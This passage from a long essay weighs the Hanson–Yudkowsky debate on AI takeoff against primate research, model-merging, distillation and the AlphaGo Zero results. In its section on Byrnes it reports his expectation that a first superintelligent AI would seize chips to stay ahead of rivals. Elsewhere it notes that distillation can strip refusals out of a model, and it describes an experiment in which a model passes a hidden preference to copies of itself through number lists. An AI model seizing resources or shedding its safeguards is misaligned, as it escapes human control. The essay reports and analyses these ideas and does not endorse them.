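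Experiments support Hanson's view that the difference lies largely in learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. The two groups did about equally well at tracking hidden objects, judging quantities and using tools. On the social tests, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about 36%. The testers were human, which probably helped the children, but it's hard to see why that would matter so much on one kind of test and so little on the other.

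Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) tested accumulation directly with a three-stage puzzle box, in which each stage depended on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage. Several three- and four-year-old children reached it within two and a half hours, and the children who did best had been shown what to do by other children, had copied them or had received a share of their rewards. Chimpanzees can also learn from each other, however. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) left a different puzzle with chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary for three months, and none of them solved it. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and 14 others learned to solve it.

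Human history supports the same conclusion. People with roughly modern brains lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and the brain has changed little since, so a new brain design did not make modern cities more powerful than bands of hunters.

But a small change in the brain may still have made culture possible. The abilities to copy an action exactly and to see what a pupil has misunderstood are features of the brain that chimpanzees mostly lack. The experiments cannot separate the effects of brain design from those of culture, because humans and chimpanzees differ in both.

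Yudkowsky also noted that chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society, even though human culture is all around them. Hanson replied that people with low test scores cannot do top-level science either, and that nobody thinks they lack some special piece of architecture. He thought chimpanzees were clever enough for simpler jobs but unwilling to do them. Humans have domesticated only a tiny fraction of animal species, and most animals will not take orders.

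Unwillingness is a weak explanation for why other animals don't acquire human culture. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, at home alongside their baby son, and continued for nine months. She learned to obey spoken commands, at first better than he did, but never learned to say a word. Later researchers spent years teaching chimpanzees hand signs, which suit them better than speech, and the animals learned many signs but little or no grammar. Dogs are very obedient, yet they do no science. Yudkowsky was right that access to human culture is useless without a brain that can take it in.

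Research on brain size complicates both accounts, because by neuron count the human brain is mainly an ordinary primate brain on a larger scale. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count brain cells by dissolving the tissue into a uniform mixture and counting the nuclei in a sample. Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009) used it to estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to what one would expect of any primate with a brain that large. Chimpanzees are estimated to have about 28 billion.

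If scale explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees, the comparison is evidence that compute matters, and several AI projects can buy more compute. It also shows that a threefold increase in neurons can produce abilities that were almost absent before, which counts against smooth progress. But neuron counts don't show how the neurons are connected, so an important change in wiring may have accompanied the increase.

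The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is hard to apply to AI. Developers already train AI systems on most human writing, so these systems do not have to start culture from nothing as early humans did. To repeat the human leap, an AI would need a different kind of advantage, such as being far better at working things out for itself, and the comparison does not show that any such advantage remains to be found. Humans also won so completely partly because chimpanzees could not copy them, and there is no obvious equivalent barrier between AI companies, which hire one another's engineers.

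### Byrnes's case for a simple core of intelligence

The fullest recent argument for something like Yudkowsky's position comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies brain algorithms and AI safety as a research fellow at Astera. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered and that language models lack it.

His evidence is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which consists of about a hundred million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. Byrnes thinks the whole sheet runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out almost blank and learns from experience to see, talk and plan. Even if he is wrong about this, he adds, the instructions for a brain fit into the human genome, and little evolution separates us from chimpanzees. People with this one design went on to invent farming, science and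 rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

Byrnes illustrates what he thinks language models lack with the example of deaf children in Nicaragua, who created a new sign language without having a grammatical language to learn from. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not do this. People can also learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brains. Many economists expect people to do research and development for each new use of AI, and many AI researchers expect AI systems to take over that work. Byrnes thinks the right design would make most of it unnecessary.

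His numbers are extreme:

| What Byrnes estimates | His figure |
|---|---|
| Time until someone finds the new design | probably 5 to 25 years |
| Compute to train it to human level | under a thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Work needed to go from first impressive results to superintelligence | perhaps 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for the same step | 0 to 2 years |

He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He contrasts his estimate of 30 person-years with the millions estimated for the same step in the scenario *AI 2027*. Unlike Yudkowsky, he expects a sudden takeoff even if the AI does nothing to improve itself.

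The low compute estimate means a small team could compete after all, but so could its rivals. Byrnes says that once people know the design, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. To stay ahead, a project would have to keep the design secret, or its AI would have to act before the others finished theirs. He expects the first AI to have time to act, because it could seize chips and use them to become even more capable.

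One objection is that, given the rewards, someone should have found the algorithm already. Byrnes replies that people sometimes miss good ideas for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases and Judea Pearl's simple framework for cause and effect. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that had stayed open despite a million-dollar prize. A related argument appears in the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 reply to Hanson. Hanson complained that the author rejected his historical trends but offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would advance. The author replied that highly capable designs should not be very complex, and asked why the path to the first one should be long. This does not answer Hanson's complaint, because even an idea that is short when written down can take centuries to find.

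Byrnes also wrote that language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, which naturally limits them to existing human knowledge, and that he expected them to remain research aids comparable to a search engine. Both statements are hard to reconcile with what happened in 2026, when AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. His own test is more demanding. He asks whether an AI could found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help, which the proofs do not settle.

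The most detailed reply to Byrnes came from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt argued that before anyone has the full design, people will have weaker versions of it and will combine these with language models. A method that can eventually train a superintelligence on one gaming card will at first need far more computing power. So he expects that someone with a much bigger cluster of chips will use it to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before then. He added that a simple core does not imply quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but developers still needed many years to bring them to their present level.

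Byrnes doubted that the combination would help. He argued that a language model tends to repeat a phrase in the context where it saw it, whereas a person who hears something she doesn't understand asks about it. He thought that adding a habit of imitation would interfere with this kind of learning. Greenblatt answered that language models apply what they learn in quite different contexts, and that humans also learn a lot from other humans, whatever one calls the process.

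Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps small changes that are useful at the time, the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts, each with some value on its own. If there are twenty parts, a team that had found eight should already have something useful. A third commenter pointed out that copying is different from inventing. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

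If partial versions of the new design are useful, the companies with the most compute will probably notice and exploit them first, and the rest of the industry will see it happening. If they are useless until nearly complete, a small group could surprise everyone, but Byrnes has no example of a general learning system that developed this way. Neural networks recognised handwriting and then photographs long before they could hold a conversation, so their history supports Greenblatt's view.

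Byrnes has since looked for support in the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that the core learning algorithm has improved by perhaps a factor of ten since 2018, not counting the move to the transformer and one correction to how developers set the size of their models. He relied partly on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), in which small-scale tests accounted for less than a tenfold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Byrnes infers that once researchers have the right basic idea, they soon get close to the best they can do with it, so a new idea could mature quickly. He does not consider this very strong evidence. It is also weak evidence about who would benefit, since the transformer's inventors published their design and every serious developer adopted it.

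In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never reach general intelligence, and asks how long a replacement might take. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere between two breakthroughs, and the last one came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer was then nine years old, which gives a 50% chance of an equally important idea within nine more years and a 25% chance within three.

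This method is very rough, and it treats one breakthrough as a guide to the next. Alexander's other point matters more here. The large developers already have the chips, and he expects them to turn to new designs when language models stop improving. A new design would then start at the scale language models had already reached. On that view, even an insight as large as the one Byrnes imagines would arrive in an industry ready to exploit it.

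### Yudkowsky's forecasts about neural networks and hardware

Yudkowsky made forecasts too, and some of them have aged as badly as Hanson's claim about raw data. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", a December 2008 post, he recalled meeting a man who hoped Yudkowsky was using neural networks in his work. Yudkowsky thought to himself that he emphatically was not. The man said neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky answered that not knowing how something works is a fact about the observer and cannot be what makes it work.

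The logic is sound, but Yudkowsky also expected that people would have to understand intelligence in some depth before they could build it, and he was wrong about that. Developers trained neural networks that can do a great deal of skilled intellectual work, and they still understand only parts of how those networks do it. Pearl's Bayes nets, Yudkowsky's model of a deep insight, play little direct role in the leading systems. But Yudkowsky wanted to build an AI whose goals he could be sure of, and a system that nobody understands is a bad choice for that, so his objection to such systems holds up much better as advice about safety than as a forecast of what would work.

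Yudkowsky also forecast that, with the right design, a desktop computer of that time could run a human-level mind. Such a machine had perhaps four gigabytes of memory and could do about fifty billion calculations a second. Today's small open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download and run, give this some support. One such model may have four billion of these numbers, which take up two gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each. It needs about eight billion calculations to produce each word or piece of a word, so the old desktop could in principle produce a few of these a second. Models of this size can hold a conversation, write short programs and solve school mathematics problems. They are well below human level in most respects, but nobody in 2008 had a program that could do all of this on any computer.

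By the figure Byrnes uses, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would have taken the desktop more than twelve million years. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* put a human brain's lifetime computing at roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations, which would still take the desktop about 190,000 years. A team in 2008 would have needed either a vastly more efficient way to learn or a finished mind to copy onto the disk. Yudkowsky's estimate could still be true of some undiscovered design, but no one has come close to demonstrating it, and existing systems took far more compute to create than a small team could have afforded.

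Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, therefore surprised both men. Hanson had not expected a general learner to get so far on text that nobody had prepared for it, and Yudkowsky had not expected people to get so far without understanding what they were building. In 2023 Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was smarter than he had thought this technology would become. He has also suggested that events went further in his direction than he had predicted, while some critics think they went in a direction neither man had considered. The critics have the better case, because the outcome partly fits both men's views. The core design is general and fairly simple, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, but it became powerful only when developers gave it enormous amounts of human content and compute, which Hanson had named in 2011 as the main sources of a future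 superintelligence's abilities.

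## Whether what one AI system has learned can be passed to another

Language models got most of their content from human writing, which any developer can collect. But training also gives a model abilities that nobody has written down, and Hanson's argument depends on those passing easily between projects too. In 2008 Yudkowsky explained why he thought they would not.

### The apple argument and Hanson's reply

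Yudkowsky argued against a scenario he attributed to Hanson, in which many specialised AI systems trade knowledge and skills and improve together as an economy. His argument appears in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", one of the posts that he and Hanson collected. He asked readers to imagine two AI systems that run exactly the same program. Each sees an apple for the first time, forms a concept of it, and builds further thoughts on that concept. The two systems need not store the concept in the same way, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. They could look at the same apple to identify one concept they share and start building a shared vocabulary, but they would need a special language to do this. Yudkowsky expected this to be much harder for systems with different designs.

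Yudkowsky pointed to the AI of the day as evidence. Someone writing a chess program could get a database of past games, but not the concepts that another chess program had already formed. It was easier to start from standard examples and have the new program learn everything again, and cheaper computing would make this easier still. He thought improvements to a system's code would also be hard to transfer, because a change that suits one design may be useless in another. He therefore expected that other systems would not benefit from what one system gained by rewriting itself, or from any further gains it built on those.

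He allowed some exceptions. Systems built by the same programmers on the same design might exchange content with a fair amount of work, and a new general algorithm would be easier to transfer than raw content. But he thought that only very sophisticated systems could use one another's algorithms, and that a takeoff would already have begun by the time many such systems existed.

Hanson replied three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He took the variety of AI designs as a sign that the field was young. New technologies, he wrote, nearly always start out in a dizzying range of styles, and early examples included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. Then people find out what works, popular approaches benefit further from their popularity, and competitors settle on small variations of the accepted design. He argued that the researchers Yudkowsky met at AGI conferences had incompatible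 designs because visionaries usually do, whereas companies that sell software try much harder to follow standards. In an earlier post, Hanson had listed shared standards among the things that keep competitors close together, since a firm can make better use of a rival's leaks if both build in similar ways.

This reply leaves part of the apple argument unanswered. Yudkowsky had said that even two copies of one program would end up with different internal codes, so sharing a standard design would not by itself let systems exchange concepts. Hanson's argument also requires that the codes match, or that systems have a method of exchange that does not depend on them.

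### Most developers settle on the transformer

Hanson was right about convergence. Developers adopted the transformer for nearly all large language models and soon used it for images and speech too. Improvements to the design then spread between projects. In 2021, for example, Jianlin Su and colleagues at Zhuiyi, a company in Shenzhen, published a new way for transformers to represent the positions of words. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek built it into their models.

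That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's expectation that an improvement to one system would rarely fit another. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he had come to accept, before the transformer existed, that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, though he kept his overall position.

Model designs have only partly converged. Developers still divide text into pieces in different ways, and many models, but not all, use only part of their network for each piece. More importantly, even two transformers of identical size and layout do not have interchangeable parts. Training starts from random numbers, so a block of numbers from the middle of one trained network is normally useless in the middle of another.

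### Fine-tuning and small add-on modules

The simplest way to pass on everything a model has learned is to copy the model. A trained model is a file of numbers. For a leading model, the file probably takes up several terabytes, according to Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Anyone who has the file has all the model's abilities and can build on them. Some companies therefore guard their best models closely, while others publish theirs as open-weight models.

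A developer with such a file can adapt it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A hospital that wants to sort patients' letters by urgency can take a general model and train it on a few thousand letters that its staff have sorted, instead of training a network on English from scratch. This practice was common before chatbots. Researchers trained networks to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted them to medical scans.

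Developers often leave a model's original numbers alone and train a small add-on instead. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published the most popular method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in 2021. A typical grid of numbers inside a language model might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. LoRA multiplies two thin strips of numbers to produce a correction, which it adds to the grid. If each strip is eight numbers wide, the two together contain 65,536 numbers, less than 0.4% as many as the grid. Hobbyists and companies now exchange thousands of these add-ons as small files.

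An add-on of this kind works only with the model it was made for, or a closely related one, because it corrects that model's internal code. It is therefore evidence for Hanson's view of how much developers share and for Yudkowsky's view of what limits that sharing.

Joining two unrelated networks requires a translator between their codes, much as Yudkowsky said, but training the translator can take little computation. In 2023 Haotian Liu and colleagues connected an existing image network to an existing language model so that the language model could answer questions about pictures. They trained a small connecting layer on about 600,000 captioned pictures to turn the image network's code into something the language model could use. They then fine-tuned the language model as well. The whole job took less than a day on eight chips, far less computation than training the two original networks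 had taken.

### Why averaging works only for models with a common ancestor

Two fine-tuned copies of the same model can also be combined without further training. A developer averages each number in one copy with the corresponding number in the other and uses the result as a new model. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) averaged several versions of an image model that they had fine-tuned with different settings. The averaged model was often more accurate than the best single version and took no more computation to run.

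If the two models have no common ancestor, averaging usually destroys both. A very small network shows why. Suppose its job is to score apples, and it has two internal units. In network A, the first unit measures redness and the second measures bruising. The network multiplies the first by 4 and the second by −2, and adds the results. Network B has learned exactly the same rule but happens to have its units the other way round:

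| | First unit measures | Second unit measures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | redness | bruising | 4 × first − 2 × second |
| Network B | bruising | redness | −2 × first + 4 × second |
| Average of A and B | half redness, half bruising | half redness, half bruising | 1 × first + 1 × second |

Both original networks give a red, unbruised apple a score of 4 and a green, bruised one a score of −2. The averaged network gives both apples a score of 1, so its scores don't separate good apples from bad ones, even though the original networks agree on every apple.

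The units in a layer of 4,000 can be arranged in so many orders that the number of orders has over 12,000 digits, so two separately trained networks practically never have their units in the same order by chance. Fine-tuned copies of one model avoid this problem because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so a unit that measured redness in the original still measures it in both copies. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) showed that one can sometimes reorder the units of one network to match another before averaging the two. This worked well for some separately trained image networks, but it has not become a routine way to combine large language models.

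Averaging fits the apple argument well. Yudkowsky correctly expected separately trained systems to have incompatible codes even if they ran the same program. He also expected exceptions among systems of the same family, but he thought exchanging what they had learned would take considerable work, whereas for closely related systems it takes a few lines of code.

### How distillation gets around the problem

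In distillation, a developer gives questions to a stronger model, the "teacher", and trains another model, the "student", to produce similar answers. The method uses the teacher's answers rather than its internal workings, so the two models do not need compatible codes. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean at Google developed the best-known version in 2015 for networks that recognised images and speech. Toner explains that developers of language models now often use the word more loosely, for any training of one model on another's output.

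In the 2015 version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the student's. Training adjusts the student's numbers to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

L = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + …)

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "She bit into a crisp, red", and only three words can come next:

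| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after some training |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| pepper | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| pear | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Loss | 0.61 (the minimum) | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Each step of training pushes the student's score for a word up or down in proportion to the difference between the teacher's probability for that word and the student's. At the start, it pushes "apple" up by 0.30 units, "pepper" up by 0.05 and "pear" down by 0.35. An ordinary text would have supplied only the word its author used, while the teacher's probabilities also show that "pepper" would have been reasonable and "pear" rather odd.

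Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed how much such probabilities can convey. They used a larger network's probabilities to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, but left every picture of a 3 out of the small network's training data. At first, the small network answered "3" too rarely. After they corrected for that, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the larger network gave for pictures of other digits, such as a small probability that a certain 2 was a 3.

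Companies that sell access to a model seldom reveal all its probabilities, but a student can also learn from the model's text, though less efficiently. If the teacher completes the sentence about the crisp, red fruit a hundred times, about 80 of the completions will be "apple", and a student trained on all hundred will learn roughly the right proportions. One advantage of using text is that it works even if the two models divide words into pieces differently. Neither method requires the student to be a transformer.

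Yudkowsky had distinguished raw examples, which programs could share, from finished thoughts, which they could not. A solution that a strong model writes out step by step is both. A model trained on such solutions still has to do its own learning, as Yudkowsky expected, but its examples already contain much of another system's thinking.

### What distillation carries over and what it loses

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published one of the clearest comparisons in January 2025. It had trained a large model, R1, to reason through problems by trial and error. It then fine-tuned smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. For comparison, it also took one of Alibaba's models and trained it by trial and error without a teacher. These are the scores on a difficult mathematics contest for American school students and on a set of multiple-choice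 science questions at graduate level:

| Model | Size (billions of learned numbers) | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Trained without a teacher | 32 | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The largest student in the table was about a twentieth of R1's size, yet it scored within eight points of R1 in mathematics and far above the model that developed its reasoning without a teacher. The smallest student retained little of R1's ability, and guessing would have scored 25% in science. DeepSeek was copying its own model and had full access to the model's reasoning, so an outside company would probably do less well.

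Copying can also take much less computing. In May 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team compared two ways of improving a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters. Trial and error raised its score on the same mathematics contest to 67.6%, using about 17,900 hours of chip time. Distillation from a larger Qwen model instead raised it to 74.4%, using about 1,800 hours.

These figures leave out the cost of making the teacher. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that distillation generally saves computing overall if the teacher already exists or will train several students, provided the student's training run is not too long. A developer who has to build a teacher for a single student usually does better to train the student directly. For a company that is catching up, the teacher already exists because the leader paid for it.

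A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. Busbridge and colleagues found that students could get worse when the teacher was too far ahead of them. Yuetai Li and colleagues (2025) found that on reasoning tasks, models with up to about 3 billion parameters often learned more from short, simple solutions than from the long ones that the strongest models wrote.

Students also learn best what their examples cover. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open-weight models on answers from ChatGPT, and human raters at first thought the results were excellent. More careful tests showed that the students had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but had improved little on tasks that the examples did not cover, including questions of fact. A few hundred thousand answers can teach a student a method for solving equations it has never seen, but they cannot teach it every individual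 fact, such as the date of every battle.

Distillation may also strip out the safeguards that developers build into a model. The White House warned in April 2026 that this could happen when Chinese companies distill American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The warning was an accusation in a trade dispute, not an experimental result, but it is plausible, because a student model trained on a thousand solved problems and no refusals has no examples of when to refuse.

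### Whether different models come to represent things alike

If separately trained models ended up with similar internal codes, passing knowledge between them would be much easier than the apple argument implies. Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell tested this in 2025 with embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a long list of numbers so that a computer can search for passages with similar meanings. Two such models give the word "apple" completely different lists, but in both, the list for "apple" may be close to the one for "pear" and far from the one for "carburettor". Similarly, two maps of a country show the same towns as neighbours even if one map is upside down.

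Jha and colleagues trained a translator between pairs of these models without information about which lists came from the same text, so it had to line up the two codes from their overall shape alone. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in direction and 0 means no relation, its best translations scored 0.92. Yudkowsky's two systems had to look at the same apple to find a concept in common. The translator needed no such shared example, but both models had learned from enormous amounts of similar human text, which his systems had not.

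Researchers still disagree about how far the likeness goes. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) argued that the usual measures make large networks look more alike than they are. When they corrected for size, most of the apparent similarity in overall layout between image and language models disappeared, but the models still tended to place the same things next to each other.

Tianyu Fu and colleagues (2025) let one language model pass its internal state directly to another. They trained a small network to convert the first model's working memory of a question into a form the second could use. Pairs of models connected this way answered about 3 to 5% more accurately than pairs that communicated in text, and roughly twice as fast. But each pair needs its own trained converter, and the transfer helps the second model with one question without giving it a lasting skill.

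Another experiment from 2025 suggests that a model can pass some traits only to related models. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write nothing but lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on those lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. When they fine-tuned a model from an unrelated family instead, the preference did not carry over. The numbers contained traces of the first model's internal code that only related models could pick up. Ordinary knowledge can also pass between unrelated models, because a model can put it into words.

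### Written skills and tools

Some of what makes an AI system useful is now outside the network. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced "skills" for its Claude models. A skill is a folder of plain-English instructions, sometimes with short programs, that the model reads when they are relevant to its task. A company might write one that explains how it formats invoices and which mistakes to check for. Anthropic later published the format as an open standard, and OpenAI's and Google's coding agents can read the same folders. In 2024 Anthropic had also published a common way to connect models to databases and other programs, which OpenAI and Google adopted the following year.

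Xiangyi Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such files help agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Their test, SkillsBench, has more than 80 tasks from fields such as health care and software engineering. Skills that people had written and checked raised the average success rate by about 16 percentage points. The gain was only about 5 points in software engineering, where the models already knew a great deal, and on some tasks the skills lowered the success rate.

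A skill file is close to the kind of finished know-how that Yudkowsky said in 2008 nobody could buy and plug into a new system. It needs no translation because all the leading models can read English. Each model needed an enormous amount of training to learn to read, and that training is why the instructions can now be so short.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

Distillation works on any model whose answers a developer can collect, so a company that sells access to its model gives rivals some chance to learn from it. American companies restrict distillation in their terms of use, but in early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that Chinese firms were doing it. Toner told the Senate that Anthropic gave the most detail. The company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

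On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory on distillation. *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that the advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three firms Anthropic had accused. It also listed which American models each firm had used and for what, including mathematics and checking code. The agencies put the total at billions of tokens since late 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies concluded distillation was central to the companies' strategy and more than a supplement to their own work.

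China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless. Its statement, which appears in National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. Both governments were preparing for a summit and had reasons to put their case strongly. But the point that matters for Hanson and Yudkowsky is that neither government denied that one company's model can learn from another's.

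It is harder to say how much of China's progress distillation explains. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, NDTV, November 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual training examples, which they used to improve one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

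An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner had argued in April that distillation clearly helped but was unlikely to be the main factor, since it can speed up or replace only some stages of a model's training.

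The quantities fit her description. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Ten billion tokens of American output would be less than 0.1% of that, so these companies cannot have got most of their models' general knowledge from it. But training other models on R1's output showed that fewer than a million good examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning. To find out how much American output contributed, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without it, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading model.

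The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a different conclusion, that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models (quoted in AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). That would be true of a company that only copied, but a student model can keep learning after it has learned all it can from its teacher, for example by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. R1 learned to reason largely in this way.

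Distillation also depends on whether the leader lets others use its model. Hanson's UberTool kept its improvements to itself, and Yudkowsky's brain in a box had no customers. A project that never let outsiders use its best model would give rivals no answers to learn from. The spread of abilities among today's developers is strong evidence about an industry that sells its products, but much weaker evidence about a project willing to forgo the revenue.

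### Who won this part of the argument

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the blogger 1a3orn compared the two men's forecasts with events and called Hanson "the clear winner" on whether AI systems could share what they had learned. 1a3orn noted that designs had converged on the transformer, that developers routinely adapted trained networks to new uses, and that they could merge related image models by averaging their weights, and concluded that the models' thoughts were not remotely in different languages.

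Several readers objected in the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. One said that two language models could hardly exchange anything except by training on each other's output. Another sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because developers mostly train each new model from scratch and discard the old one. A third doubted that anyone could easily combine a model containing fact X with one containing fact Y to get a model containing both. Another reader replied that few people had tried to combine language models because most models had been trained on much the same text and would gain little from being combined.

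The critics were right about the mechanism, since developers still cannot transfer a piece of knowledge directly from one network to an unrelated one. 1a3orn's best example, averaging, works only on networks from the same family. Yudkowsky used this limit to argue that improvements would stay local, but Hanson's forecast on that question was much better. Text has proved good enough as a common format for passing one system's abilities to another, at a fraction of the cost of developing them.

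1a3orn also conceded to Yudkowsky's side that people were the ones passing knowledge between AI systems. In 2023 no AI system was independent enough to trade knowledge with another, whereas Yudkowsky had been writing about systems that would do so themselves. Agents that work in teams now pass each other notes and code, but they have been worse at producing lasting content. When Xiangyi Li and colleagues had models write their own skill files before attempting a task, the files gave no benefit on average.

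Whether one project can pull far ahead depends more on how long it takes to transfer what a system has learned than on who transfers it. Engineers may need weeks or months to collect a rival's answers, check them and train a new model. This keeps companies close together only if the leader's next large advance takes longer than that.

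## What the Go programs showed

The board game Go offers a way to measure how long rivals need to catch up. One laboratory made a large advance in Go and published its method but did not release the program. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote about the result at the time.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human players. In October 2017 *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules alone.

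### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. The network takes in the positions of the stones and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Its weights are random at the start, so it first plays at random.

Before each move, the program looks ahead 1,600 times, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each time, it follows a line of play by choosing the move with the highest score:

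score = V + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average result the program has found after that move, P is the probability the network gave it, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose the program has tried move A nine times, with an average result of 0.5, and move B once, with a result of 0.4. The network gave A a probability of 40% and B 20%. If c is 1, A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.72, so the program tries B next, although A has the higher average.

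The search tries good moves more often, so the final counts are a better guide than the network's first guess. If B ends up with 1,000 of the 1,600 tries, training pushes the network's probability for B from 20% towards 62.5%. Training also pushes the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result of the game. The move part of the loss has the same form as in distillation, except that the teacher is the program's own search. The better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

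### Results, and what produced them

The first version trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it had overtaken the program that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days and rated it against its predecessors. A lead of 200 rating points means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Human games in training | Chips used to play | Rating |
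|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own AI chips. The finished program needed only four TPUs to play, but training took far more. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimated from the number of games that the three-day training run used about 6,380 TPUs, which would have cost $3 million to rent at March 2018 prices.

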